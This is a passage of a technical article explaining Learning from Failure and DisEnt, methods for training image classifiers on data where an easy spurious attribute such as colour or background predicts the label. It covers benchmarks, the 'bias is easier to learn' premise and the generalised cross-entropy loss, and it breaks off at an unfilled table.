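# Learning from Failure and DisEnt: two methods for training classifiers on biased data

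## Biased training data and the two methods

Learning from Failure (LfF) and DisEnt are two methods for training image classifiers on biased data. Here, data are biased when a property that does not define the classes agrees with the label in almost every training image. Examples include the background behind an animal, or a person's gender when the classifier should estimate age. Ordinary training tends to produce a classifier that relies on this property and fails on images where it no longer agrees with the label. Both methods try to prevent this without requiring anyone to identify the property.

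Colouring the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, can produce a biased dataset. Suppose each digit has its own colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. In the training set, 99% of the images of each digit have that colour, and the other 1% have one of the nine remaining colours at random. A network that ignored shape and used only colour would classify 99% of the training images correctly. It would also score about 99% on held-out images with the same colouring, so the usual held-out test would not reveal the problem. If the test digits were coloured at random, the network's accuracy would fall to about 10%, the same as guessing.

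The digit is the target attribute, the property the classifier should predict. The colour is the bias attribute, which agrees with the label in most training examples but does not define the class. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun et al., 2019) gives a test for telling the two apart: changing the bias attribute does not change the correct label. For example, an image of a frog should still be labelled "frog" if the background changes from a swamp to a desert.

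A red 0 is a bias-aligned example because colour alone would classify it correctly, while a green 0 is a bias-conflicting example because colour alone would classify it as a 1. Both definitions follow *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which introduced LfF. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added the bias-neutral example, whose value of the bias attribute does not predict any class. A grey digit would be neutral if grey were equally common among all ten digits. Benchmarks built like the coloured digits contain no neutral examples, but Kuang and colleagues argue that real data contain many.

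### Why colour is enough for standard training

A classification network ends in one score per class, s_1 to s_10 for the digits. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The cross-entropy (CE) loss on an image is −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct label y. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 when p_y is 0.9 and 4.6 when p_y is 0.01. Standard training, also called "vanilla" training or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over the training set, with every example counting equally.

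How far can colour alone bring that average down? On seeing red, the best a colour reader can do is put probability 0.99 on the 0 and spread the remaining 0.01 over the other nine digits, about 0.0011 each. It then pays 0.010 on an aligned image and 6.80 on a conflicting one, and its average loss is

0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 6.80 ≈ 0.078.

A network that guesses uniformly among the ten classes has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.30. Using colour alone removes about 97% of this loss, and using shape as well can remove at most the remaining 0.078. This remainder is the conditional entropy H(y | a_b), the uncertainty about the label y once the bias attribute a_b is known. Nam and colleagues define a dataset as biased when H(y | a_b) is close to zero for some attribute other than the target and the network can learn a decision rule based on that attribute.

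A network could still learn shape instead of colour, because shape also predicts the digit, and more reliably. A network that read shape perfectly would reach a lower loss than one that relied on colour. But according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), nothing in standard training stops a model from using only the spurious cue. In practice, which attribute the network uses depends on which is easier to learn, and colour is easier than shape.

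### Measuring the failure

Accuracy on data with the same bias as the training set hides the problem, so the literature uses other measures. Unbiased accuracy is the accuracy on a test set in which every combination of target and bias value is equally common. Ten digits and ten colours make a hundred combinations, of which ten are aligned. The test set is thus 10% aligned and 90% conflicting, and

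unbiased accuracy = 0.1 × aligned accuracy + 0.9 × conflicting accuracy.

A classifier that uses only colour scores 100% on aligned images, 0% on conflicting ones and 10% overall. Real networks do better because they also learn something about shape from standard training. On the 99% version of the coloured digits, Nam and colleagues found that a network trained the standard way classified nearly all aligned images and 44.8% of conflicting ones correctly, which gives the 50.3% unbiased accuracy they report.

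Conflicting accuracy is the accuracy on only the bias-conflicting test examples. It is fairly close to unbiased accuracy with ten classes, but the gap can be large with two. Half of a balanced two-class test set is bias-aligned, so a network that uses only the bias attribute scores 50% unbiased accuracy and 0% conflicting accuracy. It is therefore important to know which measure was used when interpreting scores on BFFHQ, a two-class dataset of faces. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured standard training on BFFHQ at 73.5% unbiased accuracy and 48.8% conflicting accuracy.

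Worst-group accuracy is stricter still. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into groups, one for each combination of target and bias value, and reports the lowest accuracy of any group. On celebrity photographs, its standard network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. An average over all conflicting examples can still hide such a low score if the network does well on the other conflicting groups.

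### The datasets

Colored MNIST turns the example above into a benchmark. Nam and colleagues drew ten colours at random, paired one with each digit, added noise to the shade and made versions with 95% to 99.5% aligned images. For the DisEnt paper, *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021), Lee, Kim and colleagues made their own copy, whose 1% version has 491 conflicting images and 54,509 aligned ones. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) distinguishes the coloured-digit dataset that LfF used from another dataset of the same name, which has coloured backgrounds.

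Corrupted CIFAR-10 is built the same way from photographs of ten kinds of object, including planes, cats and ships. The bias attribute is the type of image damage, such as frost, blur or noise, with one type for each class. Nam and colleagues built two sets with different types of damage, and Lee, Kim and colleagues made another mix for their main experiments, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same set.

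CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 annotated attributes. The usual target is hair colour, blond or not, and the bias attribute is gender. The correlation between them occurs naturally in the photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues created the correlation in Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

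Nam and colleagues collected Biased Action Recognition (BAR) for the LfF paper. It covers six actions, each with a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving under water. They put images showing the typical place in the training set (1,941 images) and the others in the test set (654). BAR has no place labels, and the test set serves as an approximate conflicting set. This split should leave very few conflicting images in the training set, perhaps none, which makes it an odd choice for training methods that learn from conflicting examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues later used versions of BAR in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the training images conflict.

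Kim, Lee and Choo built BFFHQ for *BiaSwap* (2021) from FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr. The target is age, young (10 to 29) or old (40 to 59), and the bias attribute is gender. Nearly all the training images show young women or old men. Lee, Kim and colleagues used a version in which only 96 of the 19,200 training images (0.5%) are conflicting. They report accuracy on conflicting test images because, they argue, the aligned half of a balanced test set would inflate the result.

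### What a method has to know about the bias

If every training image came with a note of its colour, the problem would be much easier. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, uses such notes to replace the average loss with the loss of the worst group. It looks for the network that minimises

max_g (average loss over the examples in group g).

The colour reader does badly on this objective. Its loss on each green 0 is 6.80, and it no longer helps that green 0s are rare. REPAIR reweights the training examples so that the network's internal features carry as little information about the bias as possible. This objective and REPAIR both require a bias label for every training image, so somebody must first work out what the bias is and then pay people to annotate it.

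Another group of methods does without bias labels but assumes a type of bias. ReBias, by Bahng and colleagues, adds a second network whose design restricts it to certain cues. To counter texture bias, this network has small receptive fields, so each unit responds to a patch of the image too small to contain a whole shape. Training then pushes the main network's features towards statistical independence from the second network's features. HEX, by Wang and colleagues, targets texture more directly. It computes texture statistics from the grey levels of neighbouring pixels and projects the main network's features to be orthogonal to those statistics. Both methods still require someone to guess a type of bias that matches the data.

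LfF and DisEnt need neither bias labels nor a bias type specified in advance, but they do need the bias attribute to be easier to learn than the target attribute, and some conflicting examples in the training data. Nam and colleagues describe the first requirement as a yes/no kind of human knowledge that takes much less work than annotation. That seems fair for training, but somebody also has to choose the settings and decide which stage of training to take the model from, and average accuracy on held-out biased data favours a classifier that relies on colour. According to Lee, Lee and colleagues, neither the LfF paper nor the DisEnt paper specified how it made these choices. They propose picking the settings with the best harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy. This requires a person to mark each validation image as aligned or conflicting, so "without bias labels" is safest to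 read as applying only to the training set.

### LfF and DisEnt

Junhyun Nam and four colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, released LfF in July 2020 and published it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Learning from Failure* (2020) called it the first successful unsupervised method for correcting such biases. LfF trains two networks together. The biased network, f_B, is trained with the generalised cross-entropy (GCE) loss, which gives more influence to examples whose label the network already assigns a high probability, so it comes to rely on colour. The debiased network, f_D, is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example is weighted by its relative difficulty score W, which is f_B's loss on the example divided by the sum of both networks' losses on it. A green 0 has a large loss under f_B, so it gets a large weight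 when training f_D. After training, only f_D is used to make predictions.

DisEnt, by Jungsoo Lee, Eungyeup Kim and three colleagues at KAIST and Kakao Enterprise, followed in July 2021, also for NeurIPS. It keeps the score W and the biased and debiased halves from Learning from Failure, and addresses the shortage of conflicting images, which reweighting cannot fix. When 0.5% of the images conflict, the paper's Colored MNIST has 249 conflicting images, few enough for a network to memorise. DisEnt uses two encoders, one for target features z_i (the paper calls them "intrinsic") and one for bias features z_b. Each encoder has its own classifier, and both classifiers take the two vectors joined together as input. After 10,000 training steps, the method begins feature swapping, which pairs the target features of one image with the bias features of another, such as the shape of a red 0 with the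 colour of a green 1. If the encoders have separated shape from colour well enough, the pair works as a new conflicting example.

Lee, Kim and colleagues did not give their method a short name and listed it in their tables as "Ours". The name DisEnt comes from later papers with the same first author, including Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*. Other papers use the name LDD, as in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2023), or DFA, as in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (2024), so finding results on the method requires searching for all three names. Both methods still appear in recent comparisons. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), an open-source framework for work on visual bias, includes LfF, and *EMO-Debias* (2025), a study of gender bias in speech emotion recognition, includes both.

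The biased network, f_B, emphasises the aligned examples in training and reveals the conflicting ones by getting them wrong. The network that makes the predictions, f_D, emphasises the conflicting examples. The two are easy to confuse because f_B is used to reveal the conflicting examples, which can suggest that it trains mainly on them. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) uses a different biased network, but it also gives aligned examples a low weight and conflicting examples a high one when training the network that makes the predictions. Lee, Park and colleagues removed suspected conflicting examples from the training set of f_B altogether, and the accuracy of f_D rose.

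## The assumption that the bias is easier to learn than the target

According to Nam and colleagues, a network comes to depend on the bias attribute only if that attribute is easier to learn than the target, in which case the network learns it first. LfF and DisEnt both rely on this order to train f_B. If f_B learned the target first, its errors would no longer identify the bias-conflicting examples.

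Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if a network trained on the biased data has lower unbiased accuracy than one trained on data without the correlation, and benign if accuracy does not drop. These definitions are based only on accuracy, not on how quickly or easily a network learns the bias. The claim that malignant biases are the easy ones to learn therefore needs separate evidence.

### Exchanging target and bias

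A classifier trained on coloured digits can predict the digit, with colour as the bias attribute, or the colour, with the digit as the bias attribute. The correlation is equally strong in both tasks, and switching between them changes the labels of only the conflicting images, which make up 1% of the training set. Nam and colleagues trained networks on both tasks, did the same with the two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, and measured unbiased accuracy.

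| Dataset | Target | Bias | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, set 1 | Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, set 1 | Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, set 2 | Object | Corruption | 21.07% | 79.65% |
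| Corrupted CIFAR-10, set 2 | Corruption | Object | 98.64% | 99.80% |

The correlation lowered accuracy by 46 points when the network had to classify the digit and by almost nothing when it had to classify the colour. On the photographs, accuracy fell by 57 to 59 points when the network had to classify one attribute and by about one point when it had to classify the other. A strong correlation is therefore not enough by itself to lower accuracy much.

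However, the experiment does not measure how easy each attribute is to learn. Nam and colleagues infer that colour is easier than shape because the network used colour, which makes the explanation somewhat circular. A better test would measure the difficulty of each attribute separately and then predict which one the network will use.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Beyond Distribution Shift*. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer for an image settles, which they found by running a nearest-neighbour classifier on the output of every layer. The average depth was 2.2 for MNIST digits, 3.9 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), 5 for KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and 6.8 for CIFAR-10 photographs. They then stacked two images, with the target below and the bias above. Both images predicted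 the label perfectly in training, so the network could use either. At test time they blanked out the top image.

With clothes at the bottom and the harder photographs on top, a ResNet-18 classified 98.95% of the test images correctly. With the easier digits on top, its accuracy fell to 50.75%, about chance for two classes. With KMNIST characters at the bottom, the corresponding accuracies were 98.30% and 50.48%. The result was less clear when KMNIST characters were above MNIST digits and one class had a white patch in the corner. The patch was easier to learn than the digits, but accuracy fell only to 68.78% on average and varied by about 20 points between runs. Five of the six pairs fit the premise almost perfectly, so this is stronger evidence than the role swap.

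### The loss curves

If the network learns the bias attribute first, the loss on aligned training examples should fall before the loss on conflicting ones. Nam and colleagues plotted the average loss of each group during training. With a malignant bias, the aligned loss quickly fell to near zero. The conflicting loss rose at first and began to fall only after that. With a benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

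A network that is learning colour should show this rise. As it learns that red means 0, its loss falls from about 2.30 towards 0.010 on a red 0 and climbs from 2.30 towards 6.80 on a green 0. If it were learning the digit's shape instead, both losses would fall.

The later fall in training loss on the conflicting images may mean that the network has started to learn shape, or that it has memorised those few images one by one. The curves therefore support the claim that the network learns the bias first, but they do not show that it then learns the target.

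Nam and colleagues connect their curves to work by Arpit and colleagues on noisy labels. When some training labels are random, a network first learns the patterns that the correctly labelled examples share and fits the random labels later. Conflicting examples behave like wrongly labelled ones because both are exceptions to an easy rule. The comparison also reveals a weakness, since a high loss early in training can mean either that an example conflicts with a bias or that its label is wrong.

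### Why the easier attribute comes first

Several theoretical papers derive this order for simplified networks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as linear in its weights. The kernel splits what the network can learn into separate patterns, each with a number κ, its eigenvalue. With a squared-error loss and learning rate η, the share of pattern i still unlearned after training time t is

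exp(−η κ_i t).

If κ is ten times larger for colour than for shape, the network will have learned only 37% of the shape pattern by the time it has learned 99% of the colour pattern. Lim and colleagues show that for linear networks on clustered data, patterns belonging to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. In a biased dataset the aligned examples form the large clusters, so the bias attribute is learned quickly partly because it is common.

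*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) puts commonness and strength into one condition, derived with the same kernel approximation. Let r be the share of aligned examples, and β_b and β_t the strengths of the bias and target features in the input. Early in training, the network learns the bias faster if

β_b (2r − 1) > β_t.

At r = 0.99, the bias feature has to be only about 2% stronger than the target feature to be easier to learn, but at r = 0.75 it has to be twice as strong. This suggests that the assumption is safest on severely biased data and becomes less reliable as the correlation weakens.

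Learning the bias first would matter less if the network then learned the target at its normal speed. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate how much slower it becomes. Take two classes, and suppose one part of the network has already learned the best possible prediction from the bias alone. It gives the correct label probability r on an aligned example and 1 − r on a conflicting one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability still missing from the correct label, which is 1 − r for aligned examples and r for conflicting ones. Multiplying by how common each kind is gives

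r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r).

Without any correlation, the missing probability would be 1/2 on every example. The gradient for learning the target is therefore smaller by a factor of

2r(1 − r) / (1/2) = 4r(1 − r).

At r = 0.95 the factor is 0.19, and at r = 0.99 it is about 0.04, so the gradient for the target is about 25 times weaker than on unbiased data. In experiments with unlimited new examples, Qiu and colleagues found that a network eventually learned the target perfectly, even at r = 0.99. With a limited dataset, the delay lowered final accuracy.

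LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze all of training without the kernel approximation or a separate phase for each layer. The label in their data depends on whether two input bits differ (XOR), and a third bit agrees with the label in most examples. A two-layer network can use the third bit directly but has to combine the other two. They prove that the weight on the third bit grows exponentially fast. Once it is large, the loss is almost zero on examples where the third bit agrees with the label, and the network nearly stops learning the XOR rule.

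Their theorem applies when the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. Accuracy then tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even with about as much data as it would take to learn XOR without the shortcut. For a fixed, larger share, they give simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. In the simulations, some neurons later learned the XOR rule while others kept the shortcut. In the calculation, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2r(1 − r) log(r/(1 − r)), which is about four times slower at r = 0.99 than at r = 0.9.

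These networks are much smaller than a ResNet, and their inputs are strings of bits or simple clusters. Still, like the loss curves, the results show that networks learn the bias before the target, and they explain why this order is most pronounced when conflicting examples are rare.

### Making the bias easier or harder

If classifiers rely on the bias because it is easier to learn than the target, making the bias easier should harm them more. Nam and colleagues tested this at four levels, with 99% of the training images aligned with the bias. On Colored MNIST they reduced the random variation in each colour, from a standard deviation of 0.05 at level 1 to 0.005 at level 4. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 they made the image corruption more severe. They call these levels of "difficulty", which is confusing because the bias is easiest to detect at level 4. Their main experiments use level 4.

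On the first Corrupted CIFAR-10 set, the unbiased accuracy of standard training fell from 35.37% at level 1 to 29.30%, 26.44% and 22.72% at levels 2, 3 and 4. On the second set, it fell from 32.00% to 20.71%. LfF also lost accuracy as the corruption became more severe, but stayed 15 to 21 points ahead of standard training on both sets. On Colored MNIST, the accuracy of standard training stayed between 49.7% and 51.0% at all four levels, perhaps because even the most variable colours were easy to tell apart.

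The decline on the photographs fits the assumption, but heavier blur or noise also makes the object harder to recognise. A network trained on unbiased data would presumably lose some accuracy too, and Nam and colleagues do not report that comparison for each level.

Some of the reported accuracies are also inconsistent with the formula for unbiased accuracy, 0.1 × aligned accuracy + 0.9 × conflicting accuracy. For standard training on the first Corrupted CIFAR-10 set at level 1, the paper's tables give 35.37% unbiased and 44.23% conflicting accuracy. The conflicting images alone would contribute 39.8 points, so aligned accuracy would have to be negative. For LfF on Colored MNIST at level 1, the figures are 75.91% and 68.03%, which would require an aligned accuracy of 147%. Levels 2 and 3 give possible but implausible values, such as 37% aligned accuracy for a network trained almost entirely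 on aligned images. Only the level 4 figures give plausible values, with aligned accuracy close to 100% for standard training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, both unbiased and conflicting accuracy trend downward for standard training, so the direction is probably right, but the sizes of the changes at levels 1 to 3 are not reliable.

Qiu and colleagues varied the difficulty of the bias more cleanly. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the target is computed from some positions and the bias from others. In one version, both attributes are parities, meaning products of several entries. A parity of more entries is harder to learn, so the researchers can make the bias harder without changing the target. The simpler the bias, the longer the network took to learn the target, as expected from the premise. But even a bias almost as complex as the target slowed learning considerably. The harm shrinks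 gradually as the two attributes become similarly difficult, so the division into malignant and benign biases is too sharp.

This leaves a middle range in which a bias does harm but early training does not reveal it clearly. Qiu and colleagues constructed such a case with staircase functions, which a network learns one term at a time, from simple to complex. The network made progress on the target and the bias at the same time, so it had no early stage of learning only the bias.

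Just Train Twice (JTT) and SPARE both use a network from early training to look for conflicting examples. On the parity data, both methods found them. On the staircase data and a difficult set of stacked images, the overlap between the examples they selected and the true conflicting ones stayed below 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. Giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

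Qiu and colleagues list LfF among the methods that depend on learning the bias early, but did not run it in this comparison. LfF trains f_B throughout with a loss chosen to strengthen the bias, so LfF might do somewhat better than a network stopped early. It would still have difficulty if f_B learned both attributes together. Qiu and colleagues also note that the biases in the usual benchmarks are much simpler than the targets, so good results there are weak evidence of how a method performs in the middle range.

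### What makes an attribute easy

One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Nam and colleagues' paper found the division of biases into malignant and benign unconvincing for another reason. The same bias could be malignant in one setting and benign in another, depending on the number of training examples, the length of training, the learning rate, the weight decay and the architecture. Nam and colleagues replied that they had defined malignancy only relative to a given set-up. This answer is consistent, but it means that anyone who changes the network or how it is trained may have to check again whether the bias is easier to learn than the target.

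Murali and colleagues give an example in which the network's architecture determines whether a bias is malignant or benign. Even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner, and odd digits have one in the bottom right. An ordinary fully connected network can learn the patch's position and use it as a shortcut, so the bias is malignant. On the same images, the bias is benign for a Deep Sets network, which processes small pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position, so it can't use the patch to predict the label.

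Different kinds of network tend to favour the same attributes. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested unseen combinations to find out which attribute each network used. A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour, across ten random starts. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This fits BFFHQ, where age is the target and gender is the bias.

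The same reviewers asked what makes an attribute quick to learn. One suspected that the difference was between texture and shape, with colour counted as texture. In response, the authors repeated the loss-curve experiment on pictures of simple 3D objects, using object size and wall colour as the attributes. The easy attribute was again a colour, so this did not settle the question. The stacked images of Murali and colleagues are more informative, because a digit is recognisable by its shape and the classifier still relied on it instead of the clothes below it.

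Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, give a more general answer by separating predictivity, how reliably an attribute indicates the label, from availability, how easily a network can extract the attribute from the input. They used artificial data so that they could set the two independently. When one attribute predicted 90% of the labels and a second, amplified 64 times in the input, predicted 85%, the networks relied on the second far more than an optimal classifier would. The effect was small in linear networks and grew with depth.

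They then drew images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason the places in Waterbirds and BAR are so easy to learn.

The reviewer was right that the training settings also affect how far a network relies on the bias, even when the data and architecture are fixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that, on data modelled on those of Qiu and colleagues, a network trained with Adam learned the target better and retained less of the bias than one trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that a higher learning rate also makes networks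 more robust to spurious correlations.

### Whether the attribute learned first is the unwanted one

Another reviewer objected to the claim that LfF needed no knowledge of the bias. Colour is quicker to learn than the digit, but whether colour is unwanted depends on the task, since someone training a colour classifier would want it to ignore the digit. To use LfF correctly, a user has to know both that colour is unwanted and that the network will learn it first.

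Nam and colleagues accepted that this assumption is human knowledge and described it as a single yes/no fact about whether the network learns the bias sooner than the target in the task at hand. The reviewer was satisfied once they agreed to state this clearly. But the answer depends on which attribute is the bias, so someone who doesn't know the bias can only guess. Calling it one fact also hides the decision about what the classifier should use, which training cannot supply.

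Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that the data cannot settle this by themselves. Their example has two digits, two colours and two labels. The shape agrees with the label in 75% of the examples and the colour in 85%, and the four combinations have these frequencies:

- shape and colour both agree with the label: 63.75%
- only the shape agrees: 11.25%
- only the colour agrees: 21.25%
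- neither agrees: 3.75%

Two processes produce exactly these frequencies. In one, the shape determines the label except for 25% random errors, and the colour is a bias that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the other process, the colour determines the label except for 15% errors, and the shape is the bias, agreeing with the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. If nobody records which half each example came from, the two datasets are statistically identical. Lin and colleagues show that such an alternative explanation exists for mixed data in general, so every method that uses only inputs and labels needs a further assumption.

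Suppose a method based on early learning is trained on this data. f_B learns colour and gets 15% of the examples wrong, and reweighting gives these examples the same total weight as the other 85%. Colour now agrees with the label for half of the weight, which is no better than guessing. Shape still agrees for 75%, because it is right equally often in both groups, so f_D learns shape. This happens whichever cue is the true one, but the test score depends on which it is. Suppose the bias agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test. If shape is the true cue, f_D scores about 75%. If colour is the true cue, f_D scores about 10%, whereas a network that had kept to colour would have scored 85%.

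Lin and colleagues tested both cases with real coloured digits. They compared standard training, LfF, EIIL and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). EIIL uses the errors of a biased network to estimate how the data divide into parts. IRM is given the true division and optimises for a rule that works in both parts. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Shape is the true cue | Colour is the true cue |
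|---|---|---|
| Standard training on the true cue only | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the true division | 66.4% | 84.7% |

When colour was the true cue, LfF did about six points worse than standard training. This harm was much smaller than in the calculation, but so was the benefit when colour was the bias, which was less than seven points. These data differ from the ones LfF was designed for, since the correlation is weaker and many labels are wrong. EIIL's results were closer to the calculation, as it worked well when the easy attribute was the bias and failed badly when it was the true cue. A stronger correction for the easy attribute is therefore also riskier if the premise is false.

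When the true cue is easy to learn, the risk depends on how often it fails to predict the label. In the role-swapped Colored MNIST, colour always determines the label, so f_B can classify even the conflicting images correctly, leaving no consistent errors to emphasise when training f_D. When labels are noisy or the true cue is imperfect, f_B's errors are the examples on which the correct rule fails, and emphasising them trains f_D to rely less on that rule.

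Later work has kept the premise despite these objections, partly because some assumption is needed. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), on unknown biases, describes early or easy learning of the bias as a representative assumption in the field. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) relies on it when bias labels are missing, training an ordinary network on CelebA for one epoch and using its predictions as the labels.

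## Training a network to be biased on purpose

A network that learns colour before shape is strongly biased early in training, but LfF needs f_B to stay biased throughout. On Colored MNIST, a network trained with cross-entropy ends up classifying almost half of the conflicting images correctly, so its errors no longer reliably identify them. LfF and DisEnt therefore train f_B with the generalised cross-entropy (GCE) loss, which weakens the influence of the examples from which it would learn shape.

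### The loss and its gradient

If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the loss is

GCE(p) = (1 − p^q)/q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

At q = 1 this is 1 − p, which is half the mean absolute error (MAE) between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. As q approaches 0, it becomes cross-entropy. The reason is that p^q = exp(q log p), which is close to 1 + q log p when q is small, so

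(1 − p^q)/q ≈ −q log p / q = −log p.

Cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches 0, but GCE cannot exceed 1/q, which is about 1.43 at q = 0.7. If a network that classifies by colour gives a green 0 a probability of 0.0011 of being a 0, its cross-entropy loss on that image is 6.80, but its GCE loss is only 1.42.

The gradient shows how this affects training. By the chain rule, the gradient of GCE with respect to the network's weights θ is

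∂GCE/∂θ = −p^(q−1) ∂p/∂θ.

The gradient of cross-entropy is −(1/p) ∂p/∂θ, and therefore

∂GCE/∂θ = p^q × ∂CE/∂θ.

Each example contributes the same gradient as under cross-entropy, multiplied by p^q. Nam and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to easy examples. That is true only in relative terms, because p^q is never above 1 and GCE makes every gradient smaller. Easy examples also have little gradient left to emphasise. On the score of the correct class, the cross-entropy gradient has size 1 − p, so the GCE gradient has size p^q(1 − p). The values at q = 0.7 are:

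| Probability of correct label, p | Factor p^q | Cross-entropy gradient | GCE gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Setting the derivative of p^q(1 − p) to zero gives q(1 − p) = p, so the gradient is largest at p = q/(1 + q), about 0.41. Examples the network is unsure about therefore have the most influence. The main change from cross-entropy is at the bottom of the table, where an example the network gets badly wrong loses 96% of its gradient.

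At the start of training on coloured digits, the network gives every class a probability of about 0.1. The factor is then about 0.20 for every image, so GCE weights them all equally. As the network learns colour, p rises for the red 0s and falls for the green ones, which further reduces the green ones' influence.

Suppose p is 0.99 on aligned images and 0.0011 on conflicting ones. Under cross-entropy, the aligned images contribute 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.010 to the average gradient size, and the conflicting images contribute 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.010. The two groups have about equal influence, although there are 99 times as many aligned images. Under GCE, the aligned contribution hardly changes, but the conflicting one falls to about 0.00009, roughly 1/115 of the aligned contribution.

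The aligned images therefore go on making the network more confident in colour. For a network that can use only colour, the average GCE loss is lowest when the probability of each class k is proportional to

π_k^(1/(1−q)),

where π_k is the share of class k among the images of that colour. With cross-entropy, the best probabilities simply equal the shares. At q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.3, and the best probability for any digit other than 0 on a red image drops from 0.0011 to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A real network would stop well short of this because its gradients fade, but the calculation shows how GCE can make f_B more biased than the data.

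### A loss designed for wrong labels

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, introduced GCE for a different problem, training on data in which some labels are wrong. Cross-entropy gives mislabelled examples a large gradient, and the network eventually memorises them. The gradient of MAE lacks the factor 1/p, which makes MAE more robust to wrong labels but also makes training difficult. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a network trained with MAE reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes.

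GCE is a compromise between cross-entropy and MAE. On CIFAR-10 with a 40% rate of random label errors, test accuracy was 87.13% for GCE at q = 0.7, 81.88% for cross-entropy and 67.00% for MAE.

The loss suits f_B because, for a network that relies on colour, conflicting images act like mislabelled ones, so a loss that discourages fitting mislabelled images should also discourage fitting conflicting ones. Zhang and Sabuncu wanted to ignore the exceptions because they were errors, and they used the resulting network for prediction. LfF has the opposite aim, because its exceptions are correctly labelled and are the most useful examples in the dataset, and f_B is not used after training.

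Nam and colleagues took q = 0.7 from the earlier paper, so they did not need bias labels to tune it. However, that value was chosen for noisy labels and may not be the best one for biased data.

The noisy-label experiments also show where GCE can fail. When the errors were between similar classes, such as cats labelled as dogs, GCE scored 76.74% on CIFAR-10 at an error rate of 40%, while cross-entropy scored 80.11%. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network became confident in some of the wrong labels. In another test, they trained a small network for 100 passes through the training data without data augmentation (random changes to the images). GCE reached only 64.79%, against 62.38% for cross-entropy. They attribute this result to overfitting that began long before training ended.

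GCE can therefore delay the network from fitting exceptions, but not prevent it. It may be harder to stop the network from fitting conflicting images than random label errors, because a network that learns the digit's shape will fit all the conflicting images at once.

### Replacing GCE with cross-entropy

To find out how much GCE contributes, Nam and colleagues trained f_B with cross-entropy instead and left the rest of LfF unchanged. The table shows unbiased accuracy when 99% of the training images are aligned.

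| Dataset | Standard training | LfF, f_B with cross-entropy | LfF, f_B with GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
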